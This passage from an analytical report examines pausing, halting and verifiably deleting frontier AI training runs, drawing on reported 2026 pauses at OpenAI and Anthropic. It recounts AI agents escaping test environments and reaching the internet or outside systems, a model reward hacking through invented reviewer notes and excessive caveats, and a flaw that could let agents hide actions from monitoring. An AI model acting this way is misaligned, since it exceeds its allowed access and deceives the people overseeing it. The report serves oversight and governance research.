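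At some point it becomes cheaper to start again than to finish the old run. Finishing takes 1 − f of the original computation, and a new run of equal quality takes 1/rᵗ. Starting again is cheaper once:

t > ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln r

| Share of the run completed | Break-even at 1.7 times a year | At 3 times a year | At 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 60% | 21 months | 10 months | 7 months |
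| 90% | 52 months | 25 months | 17 months |

A pause of a few months can make an early-stage run obsolete, while a nearly finished run remains worth completing for a year or more.

The real break-even point probably comes later than this. The formula assumes the old run can't use new methods, but Marin changed its model halfway through and kept its progress. A developer could also add better data or a better optimizer for the rest of a run. Finishing the old run is also less risky, since a new one could develop problems that the old one has already gotten past.

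How quickly a checkpoint loses value also depends on who has paused. If one developer stops, its competitors keep improving their methods and may publish some of them, so its checkpoint loses value at the usual speed. If the whole industry stopped large training runs, progress would probably slow, because researchers need large experiments to learn which ideas work at scale. Checkpoints would then keep their value for longer and be worth more to anyone who broke the pause.

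## What happened when developers paused training in 2026?

The training pauses that developers announced in 2026 lasted days or weeks, too short for a saved run to lose much value. OpenAI paused twice. Anthropic paused part of its reinforcement learning, and in November it postponed the start of a pre-training run.

### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time. The details come from OpenAI's August post on pacing model development and from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

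| What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|
| Frontier models running in research clusters with the ability to execute code or use internet tools | One workload at a time; many Astra workloads were still waiting on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September |

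The first row covers inference and the other three cover training. But stopping models from using tools also halts any reinforcement-learning run that depends on those tools.

OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way for models to run code, then reviewed each workload separately. It moved safety and alignment work (research on making models behave as intended) to the new environments first. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to gather evidence on how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked before OpenAI restarted the largest run. The conditions for restarting it included stronger isolation of the training environment, wider monitoring and better evidence of aligned behaviour.

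It isn't clear whether the largest run had begun when OpenAI put it on hold. OpenAI called it a "planned" run in August, but wrote in September that it had "restarted" a run it had paused. If the run had not begun, there was no checkpoint to resume from, and the hold postponed its start.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety during the pause. The blog thezvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling Heath that a lot of computing power had gone to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. OpenAI gave no figure, so the cost of the pause can't be worked out.

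The monitoring may cost more than the idle time. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the compute used by the inference it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. In the reinforcement-learning runs with published figures, rollouts took up 73% to 87% of the resources, so monitoring all of them would add about 15% to 17% to the cost of a run. For a run on 100,000 GPUs, that is roughly 16,000 extra GPUs, or $770,000 a day at $2 per GPU-hour. After about ten weeks, the total would exceed the $53 million cost of leaving the whole cluster idle for 11 days.

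### The run OpenAI abandoned

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached the internet, although the company's safety plan had assumed it could not. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报.

The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's report. At INTELLECT-3's pace, that is only six training steps, so the delay probably changed the model very little. A bigger concern was what the model could do with its internet access in that time.

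OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. ChatGPT and the public API continued as normal, according to 北京商报.

The company also announced that it would "not resume training this particular model", even though the scoring in the run had already penalised the behaviour correctly. It planned a new run with more alignment measures. That makes the September run the only termination among these cases. It appears to be the weaker kind, an abandoned run, because OpenAI doesn't seem to have said anything about deleting the checkpoints. It also hasn't said where the new run would start. If it starts from the same pre-trained model, OpenAI gave up only some reinforcement learning.

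OpenAI could have resumed training from a checkpoint saved before 20 September. It began a new run instead, which suggests that it thought the problem went back further than the last few steps, but it hasn't explained the choice.

OpenAI had set two conditions for resuming the other work. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and it had to make further attempts to break its own defences. It added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the incident, and then had teams of AI agents try to escape from the research environments. The Tribune reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, and that OpenAI fixed them and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming. Reinforcement learning and internal inference restarted on 1 October, this time with no internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training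 after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, counting from the day staff stopped the single run. The company decided on the wider pause later and announced it on 25 September, so most of the affected work was paused for between six and 11 days.

Press reports disagree about what set off the pause and when. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a wire story, dates the incident to 2 September. This is probably a typo for 20 September, the date in OpenAI's own report, since a pause from 2 September until 1 October would have lasted 29 days. Arab News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* connects the pause to a different set of incidents, which OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier. OpenAI's report attributes the pause to the internet access.

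A few days later, OpenAI also delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Delaying a release does not by itself stop training.

### Anthropic's narrower pauses

Anthropic suspended its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models because its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. An environment here is a type of task together with its workspace and scoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the length of the pause only as "several weeks".

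In that time Anthropic built a detector for models trying to escape their environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It had to adapt the detector for training, because a model penalised for getting caught could learn to avoid detection. By 31 August most of the company's reinforcement learning had resumed. Some environments still needed human review, and others needed a newer version of the detector.

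A developer can suspend an environment without halting the run by removing its tasks from the list that the control program hands out. Anthropic doesn't say whether any run stopped completely. If a run did continue on the remaining tasks, its model kept changing, so the model would be different by the time the suspended tasks resumed.

In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in the middle of reinforcement learning, was reward hacking, which means collecting rewards without doing the task as intended. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code even when the task mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to its answers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments so it wouldn't learn them again.

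This was possible only because Anthropic still had a checkpoint at least three days old and could tell that it came from before the problem. The company hasn't published the size of the run. On a system as large as Beam's, with about 10,500 GPUs, three days of training is 756,000 GPU-hours, or $1.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Abruptly stopping a run that saves after every step would lose far less, so rolling back can cost much more than the halt itself.

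In April Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. Anthropic doesn't describe the freeze as a halt to training. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and returned them to use only after repairing them. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

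### A delay before training begins

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

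UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, and that Amodei expects them to make up for some, but not all, of the lost time. Dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring teams, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

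Anthropic's delay is the only one announced in 2026 that concerns the pre-training of a frontier model. Pre-training hadn't begun, so there were no chips to halt or training state to save, and the delay doesn't test any of the mechanisms for stopping a run. The chips set aside for the run could do other work in the meantime, and the main downside is a later model.

Amodei also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic may use a new frontier model to help build its successors. He had recommended 60 to 90 days. The wait restricts how the company uses a finished model, so it doesn't stop a training run either.

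### What decided how long the pauses lasted

Restarting a large job takes about ten minutes, or under an hour if the servers have been off, and an hour is only 0.4% of an 11-day pause. Developers spent almost all the remaining time finding weaknesses, repairing them and testing the repairs. Better restart software would therefore not have shortened these pauses noticeably, but having more security engineers, or isolated environments already in place, might have.

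No technical barrier keeps a pause in place, since training can restart within an hour of the developer deciding that its conditions are met. In all of these cases, the developer had written those conditions itself. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the first pause and argued that the point is for companies to give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however many weeks that takes. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that, given market pressure, nothing guarantees they will take enough time.

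OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August with its new requirements in place, but 23 days later an agent in a training run got onto the internet. OpenAI considered this much less severe than some of its earlier incidents, but treated it as an important signal because it was the first since the security work that followed the Hugging Face incident. The company expects to have to pause again.

Neither company presents its pauses as a step towards stopping altogether. Amodei wrote that halting AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable" (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*), but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

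### How much outsiders could check

The public learned of most of these events only after they had happened.

| Event | Date | Company's announcement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | Between the July incident and mid-August | 18 August | Pause already over |
| OpenAI restarts its largest run | 28 August | 1 September | 4 days |
| OpenAI stops the run it later abandons | 20 September | 25 September | 5 days |
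| OpenAI resumes training | 1 October | 23 October | 22 days |
| Anthropic postpones pre-training | November | 30 November | Up to a month |

For three weeks in October, someone who relied on OpenAI's announcements would probably have assumed that training was still paused.

Outside checks were limited too. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported on a trial review they had done earlier that year of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. The review took place before the September pause, so it can't confirm that the pause was complete.

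The 2026 pauses were voluntary, so they are weak evidence of how a halt would go if the developer opposed it. A company that chooses to pause wants the halt to work, and it can exempt any run it would rather continue. The 2026 cases also don't show how common pauses are, because the public wouldn't know about a week-long pause that a developer didn't disclose.

In 2026 the developers had reason to focus on reinforcement learning because both companies identified their reinforcement-learning environments as one source of the misbehaviour (Fortune, 2026). Pre-training, which involves no tools, gave them no similar cause for alarm, and no developer is publicly known to have halted a large frontier pre-training run over safety that year. The evidence that such a run can stop and resume comes from ordinary breakdowns, such as the 419 unexpected interruptions in Llama 3's training, after which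 the developer always wanted to restart as soon as possible.

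## Is the model from an unfinished run usable?

Every checkpoint holds a complete model that can generate text, because training changes the values of the weights but not their number. A model from an unfinished run is worse than the finished one would have been. How much worse depends mainly on how much data it was trained on and whether the developer carried out the short final stages of pre-training.

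### Why the loss falls quickly and then slowly

Developers track pre-training by the loss, the average of −ln(p) over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An untrained model that gives equal probability to each of 128,000 possible tokens has a loss of ln(128,000), or about 11.8. The loss drops steeply at first because the model is learning patterns that occur in every batch, such as common words and basic grammar. Later improvements take far more training because they depend on rarer patterns.

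In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula to the final loss of more than 400 models. It became known as the Chinchilla formula, after a model they trained with it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rechecked the fit for Epoch AI. They recovered 240 data points from the colours on a published chart and found that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected formula for a model with N weights trained on D tokens is:

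L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The first number is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset were. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's limited size and by its limited training data. Each doubling of D cuts the last term by 22%, so each doubling reduces the loss by less than the one before.

Llama 3 405B makes a convenient example. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the run's 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations correspond to 15.6 trillion tokens. If Meta had halted it halfway, the formula would predict:

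L = 1.8172 + 0.0443 + 0.0401 = 1.902

The table compares this with other halting points. Its last two columns show the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the halted model gives to the correct token, relative to the finished model's.

| Share of planned data | Tokens | Predicted loss | Probability of the right token | With DeepMind's original constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 trillion | 1.955 | 94.0% | 90.8% |
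| 25% | 3.9 trillion | 1.913 | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 7.8 trillion | 1.902 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| 75% | 11.7 trillion | 1.896 | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 15.6 trillion | 1.893 | 100% | 100% |

The first 5% of the data brings the loss from about 11.8 to 1.955, and the other 95% lowers it by only 0.06.

A run halted at 25% also leaves roughly as good a model as a smaller, finished run would have produced with the same computation. The formula's best plan for that much computation would be a model with about 300 billion weights trained on 5.2 trillion tokens, and its loss would be only 0.0005 lower.

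These figures are extrapolations. DeepMind's models had up to about 16 billion weights and were trained on up to about 500 billion tokens, and the constant 2,085 has a standard error of 1,293. *Skaling* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's errors are more than twice as large as a newer formula's when both predict runs longer than those used to fit them.

A small gap in loss is also a poor guide to particular abilities. Most tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a common phrase, and they dominate the average. Solving an equation may depend on a handful of tokens, so a model can improve greatly at mathematics while its loss barely changes.

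### The last stage of the learning-rate schedule

The formula describes completed runs. A halted run usually has a higher loss than the formula predicts because it stopped while the learning rate was still high.

Developers raise η during a short warm-up, keep it high while the model has a lot to learn, and lower it towards the end. The traditional way to lower it follows a cosine curve. Leaving out the warm-up, and writing f for the share of the run completed:

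η = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πf))

If the learning rate η follows a cosine schedule down to a tenth of its peak, as is common, it is at 87% of the peak when the run is 25% complete, 55% when it is 50% complete and 23% when it is 75% complete.

Many newer runs keep η constant, then lower it quickly in the last 10% to 20% of steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this schedule, warmup-stable-decay, the new standard for large-scale pre-training. If a run stops before the decay begins, η is still at its peak.

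*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, 2024) compares training to moving down a river valley. Large updates carry the model downstream quickly but also bounce it between the banks. Its loss depends on both how far downstream it is and how far up the bank. When the learning rate η falls, the model settles towards the river and the loss drops sharply.

This final drop can reduce the loss more than a lot of extra data would. In *IMU-1* (2026), a small model trained without decay finished with a loss 0.063 higher than one trained on a cosine schedule. That is three times the increase the formula predicts from missing three-quarters of Llama 3's data, though the two figures come from very different models. A decay over the last 20% of steps removed the gap. A 10% decay did worse than none, which is hard to explain. The reported losses also appear to be rounded to steps of about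 0.016, so the comparison is rough.

### Finishing a halted model cheaply

A developer can add the learning-rate decay after the halt. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) provides the most direct test, using models of 33 to 360 million weights, each trained once at a constant learning rate. The researchers took checkpoints from partway through each run and finished them with short decays. The resulting models were almost exactly as good as ones trained from scratch with a cosine schedule of the same length.

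In the same experiments, the benefit of a longer decay levelled off once the decay took up about 20% of all steps. In one run of 200,000 steps, a decay of 10,000 steps, or 5%, nearly matched the cosine schedule. The largest model tested had eight billion weights, and that test was short. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) covers longer runs, of about two trillion tokens, in which long decays beat the cosine schedule on loss and on tests in Japanese and English.

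If the decay makes up a share d of all the steps in the shortened run, finishing a run halted at f takes this share of the original plan:

extra computation = f × d / (1 − d)

For Llama 3 405B halted at 50%, and at the 450 trillion operations per second that Salpekar and colleagues measured per GPU, this gives:

| Length of the decay | Share of the planned run | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Time on 1,000 GPUs |
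|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of steps | 2.6% | 620,000 | $1.2 million | 26 days |
| 20% of steps | 12.5% | 2.9 million | $5.9 million | 4 months |

If the first decay goes badly, the developer can return to the same checkpoint and try another.

Averaging is cheaper still. If a run leaves four recent checkpoints with weights θ₁ to θ₄, the averaged model is:

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + θ₄) / 4

The checkpoints are scattered around a region of lower loss, so averaging their weights gives a model closer to that region than most of them are. If their deviations were independent, averaging four would halve the typical distance. Averaging needs no further training, and one server could do it without GPUs.

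In the 2024 experiments, averaging lowered the loss considerably but didn't fully match a decay. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on a family of open models, describes using averaging during a real run. The team judged the 32-billion-weight model's progress by averaging four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart, because repeatedly decaying η to test it would have cost too much. *WSM* (2025) proposes merging checkpoints in place of the decay. Averaging requires several checkpoints, so someone who has only the latest one would need to train the model further.

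### Which abilities appear when

Few developers release checkpoints from the middle of a run, as *Amuro and Char* (2024) points out, so the evidence about what they can do comes from fairly small open models. The best-known early set is *Pythia* (2023), whose models were all trained on the same data in the same order. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) used 154 checkpoints per Pythia model to study simple skills, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet". Small and large models tended to acquire each skill after about the same number of tokens. Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens, 2% of the data for Llama 3 405B, so a frontier model would probably have these skills within days of starting training.

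Harder abilities can take much longer to appear. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Olmo 3 32B could identify which of nine sentences it was reading when its activations were altered. After 8.4 billion training tokens, its accuracy was 11%, no better than chance. The released version, before any training as an assistant, was right 90% of the time. But a simple classifier trained on the early checkpoint's activations could already identify the sentence 98% of the time, so questioning an early checkpoint can underestimate how close it is to an ability. The scores also depend heavily on the test, and when the researchers altered a later layer of the released model, its accuracy was only 38%.

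Other abilities improve more steadily. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 7,000 requests for step-by-step instructions and found clear improvement with both model size and training stage. Models that were better before reinforcement learning were also better after it, so stopping pre-training early would probably make the final model weaker.

The biggest known jumps in scores come in the final stages, when developers often switch to better or more specialized data and lower the learning rate η. *Olmo 3* gives scores for several open models before and after these stages, including on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

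| Model | Tokens seen, in trillions | Mathematics score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 → 5.7 | 48.4 → 69.7 | 71.7 → 76.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6.5 → 7.1 | 33.2 → 53.9 | 72.3 → 75.0 |
| Marin 32B | 5.4 → 6.5 | 25.8 → 49.3 | 69.5 → 75.7 |
| K2 V2 70B | 12.3 → 15.0 | 46.1 → 72.8 | 75.2 → 75.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 12.0 → 15.0 | 34.2 → 40.6 | 67.3 → 69.3 |

The scores don't separate the effect of the new data from the effect of the lower learning rate. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a small Tamil and English model, acknowledges the same problem, because the model's loss dropped just as the learning rate, the data and the length of the texts all changed. In Olmo 3's case the data clearly mattered. The team tried two mixes of 100 billion tokens for the final stage. The mix heavy in mathematics, code and worked reasoning led to a mathematics score of 60.8, compared with 27.5 for the mix that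 left these out.

A developer can apply such a stage before pre-training is finished. The Olmo 3 team tested its mixes on earlier checkpoints while pre-training was still under way. The best of them scored 57.1 in mathematics. The scores suggest that this was the seven-billion-weight model, whose finished version scored 59.8 after the same stage. A developer with a halted run and 100 billion well-chosen tokens could therefore recover much of the ability the run seemed to lack.

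Turning a pre-trained model into an assistant also requires fine-tuning, a short period of further training on examples of the desired behaviour. Early checkpoints can be fine-tuned well, sometimes better than late ones. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with one billion weights. The checkpoint trained on 2.3 trillion tokens did over 2% better on several tests than the one trained on 3 trillion, which was only about as good as the one trained on 1.5 trillion. They argue that long pre-training makes the weights more sensitive to later changes.

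This effect is unlikely to make the model from a halted frontier run better than the finished one would have been. OLMo-1B was trained on around 3,000 tokens per weight, compared with 39 for Llama 3 405B. Springer and colleagues didn't find the effect in a seven-billion-weight model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per weight.

### Passing abilities to another model

An unfinished model can also teach a smaller one through a process called distillation. In ordinary pre-training, the student model learns only which token came next. In distillation, it also learns the probabilities that a teacher model gave to all the tokens that might have come next, which contain much more information. A common form of the student's loss is:

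loss = (1 − w) × (−ln q(y)) − w × Σ p(x) ln q(x)

Here y is the actual next token, p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities, the sum covers every possible token x, and w sets how much the student learns from the teacher.

Meta used an unfinished model as a teacher for Llama 4 Maverick. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced Maverick, a 400-billion-weight model that anyone could download, and described its teacher, Behemoth, which had almost two trillion weights and was "still training". Meta claimed that Behemoth already beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. Meta varied the balance between the two parts of the distillation loss during training and said that the teacher had improved Maverick substantially.

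Behemoth may have been nearly complete by then, since Meta's post also describes its reinforcement learning. But Meta distilled it during pre-training, partly to spread out the compute needed to run such a large teacher. This suggests Maverick learned at least partly from earlier versions of Behemoth.

Meta doesn't appear to have released Behemoth. *llama 4*, a page of notes on Lockwood's personal website, says that Meta aborted it because it performed poorly, though Lockwood gives this as his own understanding. The case shows that abandoning a run, or even deleting its files, would not remove what other models had already learned from it. It doesn't show that an unfinished teacher produces an excellent student, since Lockwood considers Llama 4 as a whole a failure.

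### Halting during reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning run produces a working model at every step because the rollout fleet has to use the latest weights to attempt real tasks. The run normally starts from a model that already has some fine-tuning. Olmo 3's reasoning model, for example, trained first on worked examples and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Its scores improved at each of these stages and again with reinforcement learning.

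Halting such a run therefore loses only the improvement that further training would have brought. That improvement can be significant, as in Chang and colleagues' tests, where reinforcement learning raised the scores of three models by more than 10 points each. But the operator can use the last saved version without a decay phase or other finishing step, and that version can already write code or use tools as well as it did in its latest rollouts.

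However, a model may become more capable without becoming better behaved. When Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training, the checkpoints from those days were working models that had learned to collect rewards dishonestly. A halt can also come before the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, leaving a capable model with weaker safeguards than the finished one.

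### Halting to keep a capability from existing

A halt prevents a capability only if it comes before the model acquires it, which can happen very early in the run. Suppose a new run has Llama 3 405B's size and data and uses ten times as much computation as the developer's previous model. If methods have also become three times as efficient since then, a run with a thirtieth of the new run's computation could now match the previous model. A large model that has seen little data uses computation less efficiently, so by the formula, the new model would match the previous one after about 5% of the planned data. In a 90-day run, the developer would have to halt by about the fifth day to keep the new model from surpassing the old one.

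Halting between pre-training and reinforcement learning could prevent more capabilities, particularly skill in using tools over long tasks. But a developer with the pre-trained checkpoint could add that stage later with fairly little compute. Beam's four-week reinforcement-learning campaign used at most seven million GPU-hours, while all the operations used to train Llama 3 405B would take about 23 million at the speed Salpekar and colleagues measured.

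An order that stops only the main run would leave the developer free to continue training from saved checkpoints with a decaying learning rate, or to average, fine-tune or distill them. Most of these jobs fit on a cluster far smaller than the original, and averaging fits on one server. A halt meant to prevent a capability therefore also has to cover work on the checkpoints, unless the developer destroys them.

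## Can every saved copy be found and destroyed?

A developer can erase the copies it knows about. It is much harder to convince an outsider that no others exist, because the smallest useful copy of a frontier model fits on a single disk.

### Where the copies accumulate

Suppose a developer has pre-trained a model with two trillion weights for 90 days and has just begun reinforcement learning when it decides to destroy the run. A full checkpoint is 24 TB. The developer has kept the three latest checkpoints and one from each day of pre-training, with the daily ones backed up at a second site. Every week it gave its evaluation team the weights alone, at two bytes each, and it sent two copies with each weight rounded to one byte to a partner's cloud. The rollout fleet, like Beam's, has 8,576 GPUs, and each group of 64 holds one copy of the weights.

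| Where the copies are | Copies | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer's chip memory | 1 | 24 TB | 24 TB |
| Main memory and disks of the trainer's servers | 3 | 24 TB | 72 TB |
| Remote storage | 93 | 24 TB | 2,232 TB |
| Backup at a second site | 90 | 24 TB | 2,160 TB |
| Evaluation team | 13 | 4 TB | 52 TB |
| Rollout fleet | 134 | 4 TB | 536 TB |
| Partner's cloud | 2 | 2 TB | 4 TB |
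| All | 336 | | 5,080 TB |

The counts are assumptions, but this retention rule keeps relatively few checkpoints. A developer that saved every 33 minutes, as Meta does, and deleted nothing would have about 3,900 checkpoints after 90 days, or 94 PB. Solar Open's team seems to have kept about 390 of its 523 checkpoints, judging by how much its storage use grew.

Some copies matter much more than others. A server that leaves for repair might have a checkpoint shard on its disk, but if 1,024 servers share the checkpoint, that shard is only about 24 GB, or 0.1% of it. An evaluation copy is complete and already in one place. The two copies in the partner's cloud make up less than 0.1% of the data in the table, but either one is enough to run the model.

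The developer may have no record of other copies. Storage systems often keep snapshots that preserve deleted files for days or weeks, and engineers copy checkpoints to investigate a problem and forget about them. Models distilled from the one being trained also have some of its abilities. The developer can't recall a distilled model that the public has already downloaded, such as Llama 4 Maverick.

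### Ways to destroy the data

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the standard US guidance, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its current revision in September 2025. It divides the methods into clearing, which prevents recovery by ordinary means; purging, which prevents recovery even by a well-equipped laboratory but may leave the device usable; and destroying the device. The table shows the main techniques, with details from the draft that NIST released in July.

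| Technique | How it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting (clear) | The user writes new data over everything the device lets them reach | On flash drives, which hide spare cells from the user, and on damaged drives |
| Built-in erase command (purge) | The drive erases all its cells, including the spare ones | If the manufacturer implemented the command badly |
| Destroying encryption keys (purge) | The data stays on the drive, but nobody can decrypt it | If a key or an unencrypted copy survives |
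| Melting, burning or dissolving (destroy) | Nothing readable remains | On rented cloud storage, where the customer can't get at the disks |

Spare cells can be a large part of a flash drive. In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which the user can reach only 900 GB, so overwriting could leave old data in the other 124 GB. Bending, cutting or shooting through a drive is also unreliable, because a laboratory may be able to read what is left. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding for all but the least sensitive data, because even a small fragment of a modern drive can hold a lot of data.

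Destroying the encryption keys is the fastest method. A developer can encrypt each checkpoint with its own key and then encrypt all of those keys with one master key. If it destroys every copy of the master key, and no unencrypted copy of the other keys survives, all 183 checkpoints in remote storage and backup become unreadable within about a second. Overwriting the same checkpoints, which total 4,392 TB, would take 73 minutes at an assumed 1 TB per second. According to the draft, destroying the keys may be the only practical way to purge data from rented storage.

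The method fails in several ways that a training run could easily produce:

- The developer turned on encryption after it had already saved some checkpoints.
- Someone backed up the key or gave it to a third party for safekeeping.
- The encryption software left the key in an ordinary file.
- Staff exported an evaluation copy, which has a different key or none.

According to NIST (2025), the final version clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. *NIST 800 88 R2 Media Sanitization Guidelines*, a summary by BitRaser, which sells erasure software, adds that the cryptography must have at least 128-bit strength and that organizations should record how they handled the keys.

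Encrypting stored weights doesn't protect the copies in chip memory, since chips normally need readable weights to compute. Switching off the power erases that memory. Nvidia's GPUs can also clear it while running. In their confidential-computing mode, a security processor on the chip overwrites freed memory with zeros and checks a signature on each command, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes. A verifier who relies on this has to trust Nvidia's hardware and software.

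NIST wrote its guidance for owners who want to destroy their data and know where it is. According to the draft, an organization that hasn't located its sensitive information will probably lose control of some of the media that hold it. The owner also certifies its own work, recording the serial number, the method and the names of the people responsible for each device. A developer could therefore keep one copy and still fill in accurate certificates for all the others.

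### Proving that one device is empty

A verifier who doesn't trust the owner can demand a proof of secure erasure. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), designed the method to make sure that no malicious code remained on small wireless sensors. It works like this:

1. The verifier generates as many random bits as the device can store.
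2. The device writes them over its entire memory.
3. The device sends them all back.
4. The verifier compares them with its own copy.

A verifier can check that a device's memory holds no checkpoint by sending enough random data to fill it and then asking for the data back. Random data can't be compressed, so the device can return all of it only by storing it in full, which leaves no room for a checkpoint. The only software already on the device that the verifier must trust is a small read-only program that receives and returns the data.

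For a 15 TB drive that accepts 10 GB per second, the first transfer takes:

15,000 GB / 10 GB per second = 1,500 seconds = 25 minutes

Returning the data at the same speed takes another 25 minutes. Perito and Tsudik shorten the reply by having the device return only a checksum of all the data. The checksum needs a secret key, which the verifier sends last, so the device has to keep all the data until then. Without a key, the device could calculate the checksum as the data arrived and store nothing. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random data took 59 seconds and the checksum took 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the formula.

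Checking only some of the memory is faster still. If a device has d blocks and uses m of them to hide something, a check of t random blocks catches it with probability:

P = 1 − (1 − m/d)^t

In Perito and Tsudik's example, the device hides data in 1% of its blocks and the verifier checks 512 blocks. They report a 99.94% chance of detection, but their formula gives 99.4%. A 2 TB copy of a model would take up 13% of a 15 TB drive, so a verifier would almost certainly detect it by checking only 100 blocks.

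A spot check is no use against a hidden encryption key, which takes up only 32 bytes. A developer with an encrypted copy of the model elsewhere needs to save only that key. Even the full test leaves the device some working memory, about 200 bytes in the 2010 design, which could hold six such keys. Perito and Tsudik therefore suggest including the working memory in the checksum.

The proof also assumes that the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has, that nobody has modified the hardware, and that the device can't get help during the test. The last assumption is the hardest to guarantee in a cluster. A server could send the random data to its neighbour over the fast training network and fetch it back when the verifier asked. If the verifier tested half the cluster at a time, the developer could move a checkpoint to the other half.

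The verifier therefore has to disconnect each server or test them all at once. Testing 12,500 servers with one 15 TB drive each would take 187.5 PB of random data, so the verifier would need a source of that data near every server. Researchers have designed versions of the test that time many short exchanges, so that a device that relays answers from a distant helper replies too late. A helper in the next rack would be much harder to catch by timing.

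Tests on AI hardware have only just begun. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes an attempt to wipe a tray of Nvidia H200 GPUs in minutes instead of hours. Amodo found that the GPUs hide their memory layout from the user and that a small part of the memory may be impossible to wipe. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) test whether data is in a GPU's own memory by timing how fast the GPU can process it, since data from elsewhere arrives more slowly. They treat their measurements as rough indicators, not proofs. Even for simple internet-connected devices, the first study of how erasure protocols perform on real hardware came only in 2025 (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*).

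### From one device to every copy

A proof of secure erasure supports only the narrowest of three claims that a verifier might want to check.

| Claim | What the verifier needs | What could still be hidden |
|---|---|---|
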